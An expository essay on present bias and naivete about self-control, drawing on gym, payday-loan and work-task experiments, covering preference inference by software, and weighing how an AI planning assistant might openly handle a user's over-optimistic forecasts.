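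The method also compared each person with a single similar student who had received no information. Someone counted as having wrong beliefs if she cut her postponement by more than that student did, and as present-biased if her demand for commitment rose by more than the student's. Even if the information had no effect, chance differences would put roughly a quarter of people in each of the four groups that these two tests create.

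The students had also been going to bed an average of 38 minutes later than they planned. Those who saw how far off their past predictions had been were about 13 percentage points less likely to go to bed later than predicted the next week. This result doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a student who realizes how easily she is tempted to stay up should also predict a later bedtime.

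### Free time can't explain all of the gym data

A gym member who underestimates how busy her month will be also overestimates how often she will go, but that mistake doesn't affect how much she would pay, beyond what she expects to earn, for an incentive to attend.

Sial and colleagues used this difference to test whether wrong beliefs about free time and inconvenience could explain two findings about the half of members who most overestimated their past attendance. These members made more optimistic forecasts than the other half and would pay less for encouragement. When the researchers assumed that the two halves differed only in how badly they misjudged the future effort of going, their model reproduced the difference in forecasts but not the difference in what members would pay.

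A model in which the two halves differed in β̂ did better. The estimated awareness share was about 25 percent for the members who overestimated most and 50 percent for the others, while β was nearly the same. But this comparison explains only why the two halves differed. It can't show how much members overestimated their free time on average, because the researchers could not estimate present bias separately from the true effort of going. They had to fix β at a value estimated by assuming that naivete explained all the forecast errors.

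The same people may make both mistakes. In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, participants who saw present bias only in others also tended to be more optimistic about their own free time than about other people's. Buehler and colleagues found a similar contrast in predictions of finishing times. Students who predicted when someone else would finish the computer assignment made more use of that person's past experience, and the dates they predicted were too late rather than too early.

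### Choosing a remedy

If the translator underestimates the work, she should look up how long similar jobs took. Kahneman and Tversky recommend starting from the average for such jobs and adjusting for how this one differs. The less reliable her own estimate is, the closer she should stay to the average. If she estimates ten hours, similar jobs averaged sixteen, and she gives the two equal weight, she should plan for thirteen. She could also ask by what percentage the job is likely to exceed her estimate, since that question reminds her of past overruns.

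Breaking the job into steps can reveal work she has forgotten, such as checking technical terms. But Kahneman and Tversky warn that adding up the parts can also encourage the inside view. If each of ten steps has an independent 90 percent chance of going to plan, the chance that they all will is only 35 percent. She should therefore base the time for each step on past jobs too, where she can.

A better estimate won't necessarily get her to start on Monday, and she may use up any extra time she allows herself. In the experiment with the one-hour assignment, students with a one-week deadline finished after 4.3 days on average, while those with a two-week deadline took 9.1. The students lost little by waiting, so present bias need not be the reason for the delay.

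If the translator has the time but keeps putting off the job, an incentive or a commitment contract may help. A penalty for failing to finish by Tuesday would be a bad choice, because she would have to pay even if she started on time and worked as planned. A penalty for failing to work five hours on Monday would target the late start, but she might still have to pay if an urgent job came in. Such arrangements also don't always work, as Hyndman and Bisin found with deadlines.

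## Why does experience not always correct people's forecasts of themselves?

The gym members in the study by Carrera and colleagues had belonged for about 1,000 days on average, according to Sial and colleagues, who analyzed the same experiment. They had plenty of evidence about their own habits, but they still overestimated how often they would go without a reward by about 60 percent. One possible explanation is that people are bad at drawing conclusions from their own behavior.

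### Learning from a day's work

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, tested this with participants in Munich who had two work days about a week apart. On each, they could complete up to 40 screens of an unpleasant online task. A screen took about three and a half minutes, and the pay fell from €5 for the first five screens to 10 cents for the last five. About five days before each work day, participants chose how many screens to do, knowing there was a 5 percent chance the researchers would hold them to that number. Those who remained free to choose also stated how likely they were to do at least 20 screens.

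| | Wanted to do at least 20 | Average stated chance of doing so | Did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| First work day | 70.2% | 63.9% | 53.6% |
| Second work day | 58.3% | 53.7% | 43.5% |

Some participants could win €3 for an accurate forecast, but nobody learned whether they were eligible until after forecasting. Those who were eligible did no more work than the others, so people don't seem to have used their forecasts to motivate themselves.

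Participants learned about as much from the first day as they should have. Beforehand, they put their chance of reaching 20 screens on the second day at 61 percent on average. Of those who reached 20 on the first day, 73 percent did so again on the second, compared with 9 percent of the others. Someone who starts at 61 percent and weighs this evidence correctly should move to 85 percent after reaching 20 on the first day and to 17 percent after falling short. Participants moved to 84 and 19 percent.

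Yet just before the second work day, their forecasts were about 10 percentage points too high, as they had been just before the first. Their original forecast for the second day had been 18 points too high, so they had corrected almost half of that error. A person who starts out too optimistic and updates correctly will still be too optimistic after one lesson. If people kept learning this well, their forecasts should become accurate after several more lessons, but the experiment ended too early to show this.

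Fewer people wanted to do 20 screens the second time, so they had learned in part that they disliked the task. They also seem to have learned about their self-control. Before the first work day, among people who wanted to do the same amount, those who went on to reach 20 screens gave forecasts only 7 points higher than those who did not. Before the second work day, the difference was 20 points.

About half the participants had a different task on the second day, counting zeroes in tables instead of moving sliders. They learned as well as those who did the same task twice. But both were dull computer tasks with the same pay, so the result doesn't show that someone who learns about herself at the gym will apply the lesson to her savings.

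### Seeing no need to find out

Participants' forecasts improved about eight times as much as they had anticipated. Before the first work day, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann had asked them for the chance of each combination of good and bad days, which showed how much they expected to learn about one day from the other. Those who then had a bad first day had initially put their chance of a good second day at 37 percent. Their answers implied that a bad first day would lower this only to 30 percent, but after having one they lowered it to 18 percent.

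Someone who expects to learn little from a trial has little reason to run one. A new gym member could buy a ten-visit pass and see how long it lasts before signing up for a year, but she won't bother if she thinks she already knows how often she will go. Finding out can also take effort, such as going through old bank statements. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann cite a model by Christensen and Murooka (2018) in which a naif may put off that effort forever.

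Commitment can prevent learning too. In *Learning Self-Control* (2011), Nageeb Ali analyzed a person who is unsure how strongly temptation will affect her and decides how far to restrict her later choices. If she locks her savings away, she never sees whether she would have left them alone, so she may go on underestimating her self-control and using restrictions she doesn't need. A person who overestimates her self-control leaves the money within reach, spends it and learns that she was wrong. Commitment can therefore explain why people stay too pessimistic about their self-control, but it makes lasting optimism harder to explain.

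### Remembering the visits and forgetting the absences

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann asked for new forecasts only two days after the first work day, when people could easily remember how much they had done. Gym members have to think back much further. Sial and colleagues asked them on how many of the past 100 days they had gone to the gym. On average, members recalled visits on 32 percent of days but had gone on 23 percent. Just over a third were within 5 percentage points of the true figure, and 90 percent of the rest overestimated.

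A visit to the gym may be easier to remember than an evening at home. Suppose a member goes on 20 days out of 80, and remembers all 20 visits but only 30 of the 60 days she stayed away. If she assumes that the 30 days she has forgotten were like the 50 she remembers, she will conclude that she goes 40 percent of the time rather than 25 percent. Ten times as much experience wouldn't help, because she would remember 200 visits and 300 absences, and her estimate would still be 40 percent. She would correct the mistake only if she realized that she forgets absences more easily than visits.

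Members' answers suggest that they remembered visits better than absences. A member's answer rose by almost one for each extra visit she had made, so members must have remembered nearly all their visits. But their answers were too high overall, so they must have forgotten many absences and counted some of them as visits. Sial and colleagues estimate that members were at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a day when they went than one when they didn't. The data don't show whether members forgot absences because they wanted to or because there was so little to remember.

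Sial and colleagues found that the members who most overestimated their past visits were also more naive about their present bias. They foresaw only about half as much of it as the other members did, although the bias was almost equally strong in both groups.

Inflated memories could cause optimism, but optimism could also inflate memories, because someone convinced that she goes three times a week will count a Tuesday she can't remember as a visit. Memory also can't explain all of the optimism. Members who got no reward had forecast that they would go on 41 percent of days, well above the 32 percent that members remembered. And the information that lowered members' forecasts had no more effect on those with the most inflated memories than on other members.

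*Remembering past present biases* (Bakó, Ertl and Kiss, 2026) reports that present-biased university students remembered fewer of their earlier choices in a classroom experiment than students whose choices were consistent over time. The people who most need to learn about their own bias may therefore have fewer memories to learn from. But consistent choices are also easier to reconstruct, since a student who always waits for the larger reward needs to remember only that.

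People can also forget unwelcome news about the work itself. *People may put off work after forgetting how demanding it will be* (Salvador, 2026) describes a transcription experiment by Cordes and colleagues, published in *Management Science*. Among participants who got a discouraging hint about their workload, those who were not reminded of it expected less work and did less of it early. Two weeks after the hint, they put the chance of a light workload close to 50 percent, as if they had never seen the hint. After an encouraging hint, the reminder made no significant difference, so the forgetting was one-sided.

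Participants showed no such asymmetry in a similar task about colored dots, where they had no reason to hope for one answer over another. Their optimism about the workload had not faded, on average, by the start of the final session two weeks later, just before they learned how much work they had. A translator with a memory like this could keep underestimating the work in her jobs however many she had done, even if she knew exactly how present-biased she was.

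### Explaining lapses away

A person who remembers what she did may still be wrong about why she did it. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models a person who never revises her belief about her present bias. When she behaves worse than she predicted, she revises some other belief instead.

Suppose a student has β = 0.6 and β̂ = 0.8, and each party costs her 10 units of later well-being. She goes to a party whenever she expects more than 6 units of fun, but thinks she goes only when she expects more than 8, so she goes to more parties than she predicted. Later she remembers going but not how promising each party had seemed, so she concludes that parties are more fun than she thought. This belief leads her to go to even more parties, which she explains the same way.

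If she judges a party half by what she hears about it and half by her general opinion of parties, that opinion settles at 4 units too high. She then expects 2 units too much from each party and goes to any that is really worth more than 4. Looking back, she thinks these parties were 4 units better than they were, so she believes she went only to parties worth more than 8, as she had always said she would.

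She now correctly predicts how often she will go to parties. But she goes to more of them than a sophisticate with the same β, who would go only to those worth more than 6. Heidhues and colleagues call this "apparent sophistication". A researcher who compared the student's forecasts with her behavior would conclude that she was sophisticated, with β and β̂ both at 0.8.

Heidhues and colleagues argue that experienced payday borrowers, who predicted their own borrowing correctly on average, may only appear sophisticated. If borrowers learned about their bias, experienced borrowers should have a lower β̂ than novices but the same β. But in the estimates that assume no risk aversion, β is 0.13 higher for experienced borrowers than for novices, while β̂ is only 0.06 lower. One would expect this if experienced borrowers had come to exaggerate how badly they need the money. The estimates that allow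 for risk aversion support the argument less clearly, because β is only 0.05 higher and β̂ is 0.03 lower.

The model also predicts that the student will overestimate how much a new incentive would change her behavior, because she still thinks that she cares more about the future than she does. Payday borrowers did overestimate the effect of an incentive, but by far more than naivete about present bias can explain. Gym members did the opposite of what the model predicts for experienced people. After years of membership, they predicted the effect of a reward almost exactly but were wrong about how often they would visit the gym without one.

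Smokers fit the model better. Heidhues and colleagues cite surveys in which smokers were more likely than ex-smokers to think that smoking helps them concentrate or relax, and that other activities are just as risky. People who held one of these beliefs also tended to hold the others, even though smoking could help concentration without other activities being just as risky. Smokers may have adopted such beliefs to explain why they still smoke, but people who already held them also had less reason to quit.

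Someone who blames each lapse on the circumstances learns nothing she can use elsewhere. After giving up on a diet, she may decide that this diet left her too hungry and expect to keep to the next one. The participants in Munich did apply what they had learned to a new task, counting zeroes. But they may have learned mainly that dull computer work is worse than they had thought, which would apply to counting zeroes too. Heidhues and colleagues consider the evidence for learning about the task stronger than the evidence for learning about present bias.

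### When people do learn

People seem to learn more easily when their lapses are hard to overlook. A payday borrower who fails to repay owes another fee within weeks, but a gym member who stays home pays nothing extra and may not think of staying home as a decision. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann required everyone to log in on both work days, even people who wanted to do no work, so participants had to decide to stop working.

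Higher stakes may also help people learn from experience. Cordes and colleagues cite an experiment by Florian Zimmermann (2020) in which people gradually disregarded bad news about their performance on a test similar to an IQ test. They did so less when they could earn more for accurate answers, which suggests that they had not completely forgotten the news. Sial and colleagues expect naivete to depend on the setting, because people's memories are probably more distorted when feedback is unclear, their self-image is involved, or they have little reason to keep accurate records.

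Repetition gives people more chances to learn, but the gym members had already had hundreds. In *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) studied an even more frequent habit, smartphone use. They recorded people's use with an app and repeatedly asked them to predict it. On average, people kept slightly underpredicting their use of social media and similar apps. People have much less chance to learn from decisions they make only a few times, such as how to save for retirement.

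It is hard to say which of these conditions matters most. Payday borrowers get clearer feedback and have more money at stake than gym members, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. And if Heidhues and colleagues are right, some borrowers who now predict their behavior accurately have not learned about their present bias.

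## Can software infer what a person wants from behaviour the person did not foresee?

Planning software often learns about its user by watching what she does. Suppose a program sees that a gym member goes on 9 evenings out of 30. As before, the effort of going on any evening is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $20. At least three explanations fit her record exactly, and each calls for a different plan:

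| Explanation | Later benefit of a visit | β | Free evenings | Visits | Suitable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares little about exercise | $6 | 1 | 30 | 9 | Leave her alone |
| She is present-biased | $10 | 0.6 | 30 | 9 | Help her go more often |
| She is busy | $10 | 1 | 18 | 9 | Look for free time |

Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's goals from their behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists separately developed similar mathematics. Both fields usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from some random variation. This assumption can work well. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.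 But a program that made the same assumption about a present-biased gym member would conclude that a visit is worth only $6 to her.

### Two walks to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for present bias when inferring what people want. Their example is people walking to lunch in a neighborhood with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes the farther donut branch, and she ends up eating donuts there. Beth takes a longer route that avoids that branch and reaches the cafe.

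Alice's walk is hard to explain without present bias. She would have gone to the nearer branch if she had wanted donuts all along, and she would have kept walking if she had wanted the cafe.

The program's model weights an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. This hyperbolic discounting makes nearby pleasures especially tempting, much as a β below 1 does. In an example with k = 1, donuts bring 10 units of pleasure on arrival but reduce well-being by 6 units one step later. The cafe brings 2 units on arrival and 7 one step later. The nearer donut branch is four steps from the start, the farther one is five, and the cafe is six.

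| Where Alice is | Value of donuts | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 (nearer branch) | 1.16 |
| One step from the farther branch | 3.00 | 2.42 |

Alice is naive, so she sets out for the cafe without expecting to change her mind. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She takes a detour that adds one step, because the cafe is still worth 1.03 to her at the start. If the detour added two steps, the cafe would be worth only 0.92, and she would go straight to the nearer donut branch.

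The program infers what a person is like from the route they took. It considers many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, how steeply they discount, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of bias. They also differ in which restaurants they believe are open and how often they choose at random. For each person, the program calculates the probability of taking the observed route. It then combines this with how plausible that person seemed beforehand to get the probability that each explanation is correct.

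If the program assumes that Alice knows the neighborhood, it infers that she either chose largely at random or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe, but not by too much. With the numbers above, the cafe's later benefit must be between about 5.7 and 9.3 units. If it were lower, she would have gone to the nearer donut branch, and if it were higher, she would have resisted the farther one.

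Beth's route passes a noodle shop that is closed, so she may instead have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe when she found out. The program treats this explanation as possible unless it has information about what she believed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's. When 120 people learned that the walker had chosen the cafe twice before, they rated temptation the best explanation for both routes. Other participants, who knew nothing about the walker's past or beliefs, more often suggested a mistaken belief or a preference for one donut branch over the other. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation.

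In the last comparison, the walker ate donuts twice and took Beth's detour to the cafe once. The program put the probability that the walker preferred the cafe at 59 percent, while a version without present bias inferred a preference for donuts. The 50 participants were almost evenly split, with 54 percent favouring the cafe. Because the walkers were invented, the comparison shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble those of human observers, but not that either are right about real people.

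### The assumptions a program needs

A program like this can find only the biases its designers included. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because of the planning fallacy. A program that modelled only present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

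Software can't avoid this problem by learning the biases from behavior alone. Someone who always picks the best option for her goals acts exactly like someone with the opposite goals who always picks the worst. Shah and colleagues therefore gave their program a simulated person's goals in some tasks, so that it could learn how she planned and use this to infer her goals in other tasks. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the program used a neural network to imitate planning, and the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

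Even knowing exactly how a person discounts the future is not enough for software to infer what she wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a person who can join a gym, which has a utility of −1, and then exercise, which has a utility of −16 and brings a later benefit of 30. She weights the current stage by 1, the next by 1/2 and the one after by 1/3. Joining and then exercising therefore seems worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins if she is naive. Once she has joined, exercising seems worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home.

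A second person likes being a member, which is worth 1 to her. Exercise costs her 1.5 and brings a later benefit of only 1. She joins for the membership alone, and once she has joined, exercising seems worth −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. Both people see a gain of 1 from joining and a loss of 1 from exercising, so they behave identically. But if they gave the future its full weight, exercising would bring the first person a net gain of 14 and the second a net loss of 0.5.

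Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost any sequence of choices, even if a program has unlimited data and is told whether the person is naive or sophisticated. This is a serious problem for software that uses the long-run criterion, because that criterion depends on what the person would choose if she were not present-biased. Few people probably join a gym just to be members, but a program can't infer that from her behavior, so the assumption has to come from another source.

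A person's behavior may also change as she learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied programs that try to infer someone's preferences by watching her choose badly at first and improve with practice. They proved that some methods can do this reliably under certain conditions, and that no method can under others. The people in their model eventually choose well, but many gym members are still too optimistic after years of membership.

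### Tasks with many steps

A long project gives a program more choices to learn from. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, modelled such a project as a network. Each node is a state of progress, such as "first draft finished", and each edge is a step to another state that takes a certain amount of effort. At every node, a naive person looks for the path to the end that takes the least effort, counting the effort of the next step in full and multiplying the effort of later steps by β. She takes one step and then plans again.

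In one of their examples, a person with β = 1/2 can finish a task by three routes:

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | How it seems at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

Routes B and C share their first step. The naif sets out on B, but after the first step the rest of B seems to cost 12 and the rest of C only 10, so she switches to C, the route with the highest total cost.

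Even given every cost, a program couldn't infer from her taking route C whether she was naive. A naif takes C whenever her β is below 2/3, but a sophisticate also takes it whenever her β is below 4/7, knowing from the start that she will end up on it.

Giving up partway is stronger evidence of naivete, because a sophisticate abandons a task she has started only if her circumstances change or she has misjudged the work. Kleinberg and Oren describe a naive student with β = 1/2 who has to do two projects in a three-week course. Her effort in a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. The reward for passing the course is 16. She leaves both projects to the last week, then drops out because the effort of 9 exceeds the reward, which she discounts to 8.

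If a student doesn't pass a course, a program might wrongly conclude that it wasn't worth the effort to her. When the instructor makes the first project due by the end of week two, the same student does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes.

Treating a naif as a sophisticate can be a serious mistake because a naif's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the network, while a sophisticate's can't. Kleinberg and Oren proved that whenever a naif's cost grows this fast, the network contains a long chain of chances to delay. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirmed their conjecture that this structure is the worst case.

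### When a larger reward stops someone from starting

Kleinberg and colleagues found that a larger reward can make a sophisticate refuse a task she would have done for a smaller reward. A program therefore can't always learn how much she dislikes a task by raising the reward until she agrees to do it.

Suppose a sophisticate has a present bias of β = 1/2, so she weighs immediate effort twice as heavily as later effort and rewards. She has a job that begins with preparation, which takes 3 units of effort. She can then finish the next day with 3 more units, or the day after that with 5 more.

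- **For a reward of 9**, she knows that she would never finish on the last day, because the cost of 5 would feel like 10. She would therefore finish a day earlier. The whole job seems to cost 6 + 3 = 9 at the start, so she is just willing to do it.
- **For a reward of 10**, she would be willing to finish on the last day. She knows that she would therefore put the work off, since a later cost of 5 seems smaller than an immediate cost of 3, which feels like 6. The job now seems to cost 6 + 5 = 11, and she refuses.
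- **For a reward of 11**, she accepts, puts off the last step and pays 8 in total instead of 6.

The larger reward removes her reason to finish on time. A program that assumed people always do more for a larger reward would have to treat her refusal as a random error.

Other biases make behavior still harder to interpret. In *Planning with Multiple Biases*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017) added sunk-cost bias, a reluctance to waste money already spent, to present bias. In their example, a person wants to take a single yoga class. The cheapest way is to pay 1 for a basic gym membership and 2 for the class. A sophisticate with both biases instead pays 4 for a deluxe membership that includes all classes, because she knows the fear of wasting the larger fee will get her to go. A program might wrongly conclude that she wants the other classes too.

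### What people watch and what they want

Online platforms face the same problem when they choose what to show people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl because the guest seems to love chips, but the guest hopes the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

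In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, she automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. They measure her welfare by the thoughtful side's preferences.

Suppose each item a user wants to see is worth 2.5 to her, and the time any item takes is worth 1. On one feed, she wants to see two items on average but gets drawn into two more that are worth nothing to her. On another, she wants three and gets drawn into one more. Visits to both feeds average four items, and in this model the mix of short and long visits is also the same. But an average visit to the first feed is worth 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1 to her, and a visit to the second is worth 3 × 1.5 − 1 = 3.5. The platform could not learn which feed is better for her from the length of visits alone, however much data it had.

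If the platform makes the first feed more tempting, a user's visits get longer and she benefits less. Once she expects to see more than three unwanted items per visit, she stops coming. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then suddenly disappears. This pattern depends on her thoughtful side being sophisticated, meaning that it correctly predicts how long she will stay. A user who underestimated this might keep coming back even though each visit left her worse off.

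Platforms can learn more by changing what users see. If many people leave as soon as they see a prompt to take a break, they had probably stopped wanting to watch. If automatic playback increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing that with the time they actually spend. In the example, users would say they wanted two items from the first feed and three from the second. Minimizing the gap between wanted and actual use would be a poor goal on its own, because someone who never visits has no unwanted viewing but also no benefit from the platform.

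### What goals and forecasts add

The same approach can help with the gym member who goes 9 times. The program could ask how often she would like to go next month, given her other commitments, and how often she expects to go. If she answers sincerely, the explanations predict these answers:

| Explanation | Goal | Forecast | Actual visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares little about exercise | 9 | 9 | 9 |
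| She is present-biased and sophisticated | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| She is present-biased and naive | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| She is busy and expects to be | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| She is busy but expects to be free | 15 | 15 | 9 |

A goal of 15 and a forecast of 9 suggest that she foresees a self-control problem. If both are 15, she failed to foresee something, which could be her present bias or her workload. Her calendar could help distinguish the two. If she was free on most evenings when she had planned to go but didn't, her workload is unlikely to be the reason. The calendar could also show whether someone who answers 9 to both questions is busy or not very interested in exercise.

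Her answers can also be misleading. She may give a goal of 15 because she thinks she ought to exercise, or repeat her goal when asked for a forecast.

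## Should an AI planning assistant plan around lapses its user does not expect?

Suppose a four-week gym membership costs $80 and a single visit costs $10. A user tells her AI planning assistant that she expects to go 12 times in the next four weeks, but her record suggests she will go 6 times. The membership would be cheaper than 12 single visits, which would cost $120, but more expensive than 6, which would cost $60.

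The assistant could accept her forecast and set up the membership. It could plan for 6 visits without telling her and make single entry the default. It could show her the record and ask what she wants to do. Or it could offer her an incentive or a commitment contract to help her go more often. Under all four, she can still change the plan. Overriding her decisions would need a much stronger justification than a better forecast.

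### What the extra $20 buys

If the price doesn't affect how often she goes, the choice depends only on how likely she is to go 6 times or 12. The membership costs her $20 more than single visits if she goes 6 times and $40 less if she goes 12 times, so it costs less on average if her chance of going 12 times is more than one in three. If that chance is 40 percent, an assistant that plans for 6 visits because that number is more likely would be making a mistake.

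But the price probably does affect how often she goes. Suppose free entry would raise her visits from 6 to 8. She would then pay $80 for 8 visits instead of $60 for 6, or $20 for the two extra visits. Whether that is a good deal depends on how much those visits are worth to her after accounting for the effort.

Her behavior can't settle this. The table shows two people who both go 8 times when entry is free and 6 times when it costs $10. The table assumes that they feel the $10 charge immediately, and that the effort of the two extra visits is equally likely to be anything from $14 to $24.

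| | Present-biased user | User with no present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Later benefit of a visit | $30 | $24 |
| β | 0.8 | 1 |
| Goes for free if the effort is below | $24 | $24 |
| Goes for $10 if the effort is below | $14 | $14 |
| Average effort of the two extra visits | $19 | $19 |
| Value of each extra visit, before paying for entry | $11 | $5 |

By the long-run criterion, the membership leaves the present-biased user $2 better off and the other user $10 worse off. Both might forecast 12 visits, the first because she is naive about her present bias and the second because she expects to have more free time.

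The assistant doesn't have to estimate β to help either of them. It could say that she will probably go 8 times with a membership and 6 times without one, and ask whether two more visits are worth $20 to her. It is harder to know that free entry would bring two more visits, because her record comes from weeks when she paid at the door. The effect could be larger. When Carrera and colleagues offered gym members $7 per visit, the members went about six more times in four weeks. If free entry had the same effect on this user, her forecast of 12 would be right.

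### Reasons to plan for the lapse

The main argument for adjusting is that people's forecasts of their own behavior are wrong in a predictable direction, and the errors cost money. If the user buys the membership every four weeks and goes 6 times in each period, she wastes $260 a year.

Other people may also rely on the user's plans. When a translator promises a job for Tuesday and delivers it on Saturday, the delay causes problems for her client too. An assistant could help her aim for Tuesday but suggest that she promise Saturday. A user might also stop trusting an assistant whose schedules she never manages to keep, even if it only wrote down what she told it.

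The case for planning around an unexpected lapse is strongest when the plan barely burdens the user if the lapse never comes. In *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes Theo Miller, a Forbes writer who subscribed to the *New York Times* in 2017 and wanted to stop after about a month. He had signed up online but had to phone to cancel, and he never called. The payments ended only after someone stole his credit card and he had to cancel the card.

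When a user subscribes to a service, an assistant could offer to cancel the subscription before a date the user chooses, unless the user decides to stay. Someone who would have cancelled on time anyway loses nothing by accepting. But planning around a lapse can cost the user money in other cases. If a gym user expects to go 12 times and the assistant plans for 6 visits, the plan costs her $40 if she does go 12 times.

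Reminders also place little burden on the user. A reminder to pack her gym clothes is useful whether or not she is likely to forget them, so the assistant can send it without deciding whether her forecast is right. Too many would annoy her, but she can turn them off.

### Reasons to leave the forecast alone

The user may have meant 12 visits as a goal. If so, an assistant that replaces 12 with 6 discards a goal she wanted to keep. It could instead use 12 to schedule visits and a more realistic number to decide what to buy. This only works if she knows about both numbers and what each is for.

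A low forecast might also discourage her, since people sometimes act to fulfil predictions they make about themselves. *One's Future Behavior as a Domain of Calibration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way to handle this. Every Monday, the writer lists 20 to 50 tasks for the week and gives each a probability of getting done, then hides the probabilities until the week is over so that a low number doesn't become an excuse. The following Monday, the writer checks the predictions. If four tasks have probabilities of 95, 40, 86 and 63 percent, the writer should expect to finish 2.84 of them on average, so finishing only one suggests overconfidence.

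The forecasting takes about ten minutes a week. After a year and a half, the writer's predictions were accurate, and the writer felt reasonably sure of achieving more. But this is one person's experience, and the writer knew of nobody else who did the same. The writer also warns against reading too much into one week. Someone who expects to finish 33 of 40 tasks may finish 5 because she fell ill on Monday, and an assistant would be wrong to cut all her later forecasts in response.

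Some evidence suggests that realistic forecasts do not discourage people. When Buehler and colleagues got students to make more realistic forecasts for a one-hour assignment, the students did not finish significantly later. But someone who hears every month that she will miss her goal may react differently.

Another objection is that a user's error may differ from the average. If an assistant had no record for a new user, it could reduce her forecast of 12 to 7.5, based on the average error of the gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study. But experienced payday borrowers in Indiana forecast correctly on average, and a correction based on novices would have made their forecasts less accurate.

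A sensible compromise is to start with the average and give the user's own record more weight as it grows. Suppose the assistant treats the average as worth three four-week periods of her data. If she goes 12 times in the first period, it would predict 8.6 visits for the next. After nine periods of 12 visits each, it would predict 10.9. The forecasts would be too low for a while, which is another reason to let her overrule them.

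### The trouble with adjusting in secret

An assistant that halves the user's forecasts without telling her may save her money at first. But she will see fewer of her plans fail, so she is less likely to notice that she is too optimistic. She may keep predicting 12 visits for years and make the same mistake whenever she signs up for something without the assistant.

If she does learn and lowers her forecast to 6, the hidden correction will make the assistant plan for 3, which is too low. If she discovers the correction, she may start saying 24 to get a plan for 12, and then neither she nor the assistant can trust the other's number.

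Secrecy also makes it harder for her to tell whose interests the adjustment serves. A company that earns a commission on memberships might inflate its forecasts, and she couldn't tell this apart from an honest attempt to predict her behavior.

Telling the user about the adjustment removes most of these problems. She could agree in advance that the assistant will add 50% to her estimates of working time, see her original estimate next to the adjusted one, and turn the adjustment off. For small matters, she may prefer this arrangement to answering a question about every task.

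A graph of past visits was not enough to change gym members' forecasts, so an assistant that shows a user her record could also ask, "You went 6 times in each of the last three periods. What will be different this time?" She might have a good answer, such as a new job near the gym.

### Offering an incentive

If she wants to go 12 times but accepts that she probably won't, a realistic plan for 6 visits doesn't give her what she wants. The assistant could help her find a reason to go more often.

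A commitment contract is a risky choice. By the long-run criterion, Carrera and colleagues' $80 contracts left the gym members who took them worse off on average, whatever the target:

| Target over four weeks | Average loss to those who took the contract |
|---|---|
| 8 visits | $7.91 |
| 12 visits | $18.69 |
| 16 visits | $10.51 |

A user who usually goes 6 times would be unlikely to reach 12. She might accept anyway, because many people say yes to such offers without needing them, and one from an assistant she trusts could be especially hard to refuse.

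Carrera and colleagues found that paying everyone a small amount per visit achieved the same average increase in attendance as commitment contracts, much more efficiently. A reward per visit gives people a reason to go each time, while someone who has fallen too far behind a 12-visit target has no reason to keep trying. An employer or a health insurer might pay for the reward, but if the user funds it herself by losing money for each visit she misses, the arrangement is a commitment contract again.

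The membership is a mild incentive to go, because it removes the $10 charge at the door. Carrera and colleagues don't count memberships like this as commitment contracts, since someone with no present bias may want one if she expects to go often. For the present-biased user in the table, buying the membership is reasonable even though her forecast of 12 visits is wrong.

### Which of her preferences should count?

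The $11 value of each extra visit depends on the long-run criterion. On the evening itself, she values the later benefit at 0.8 × $30 = $24. The extra visits take $19 of effort on average, so by her preferences that evening, each is worth only $5. That is less than the $10 each one costs, so by that measure she should pay by the visit.

One argument for the long-run criterion is that she holds her long-run preferences almost all the time, except on the evening itself. Gym members' willingness to pay for encouragement suggests that many people also want help acting on such preferences.

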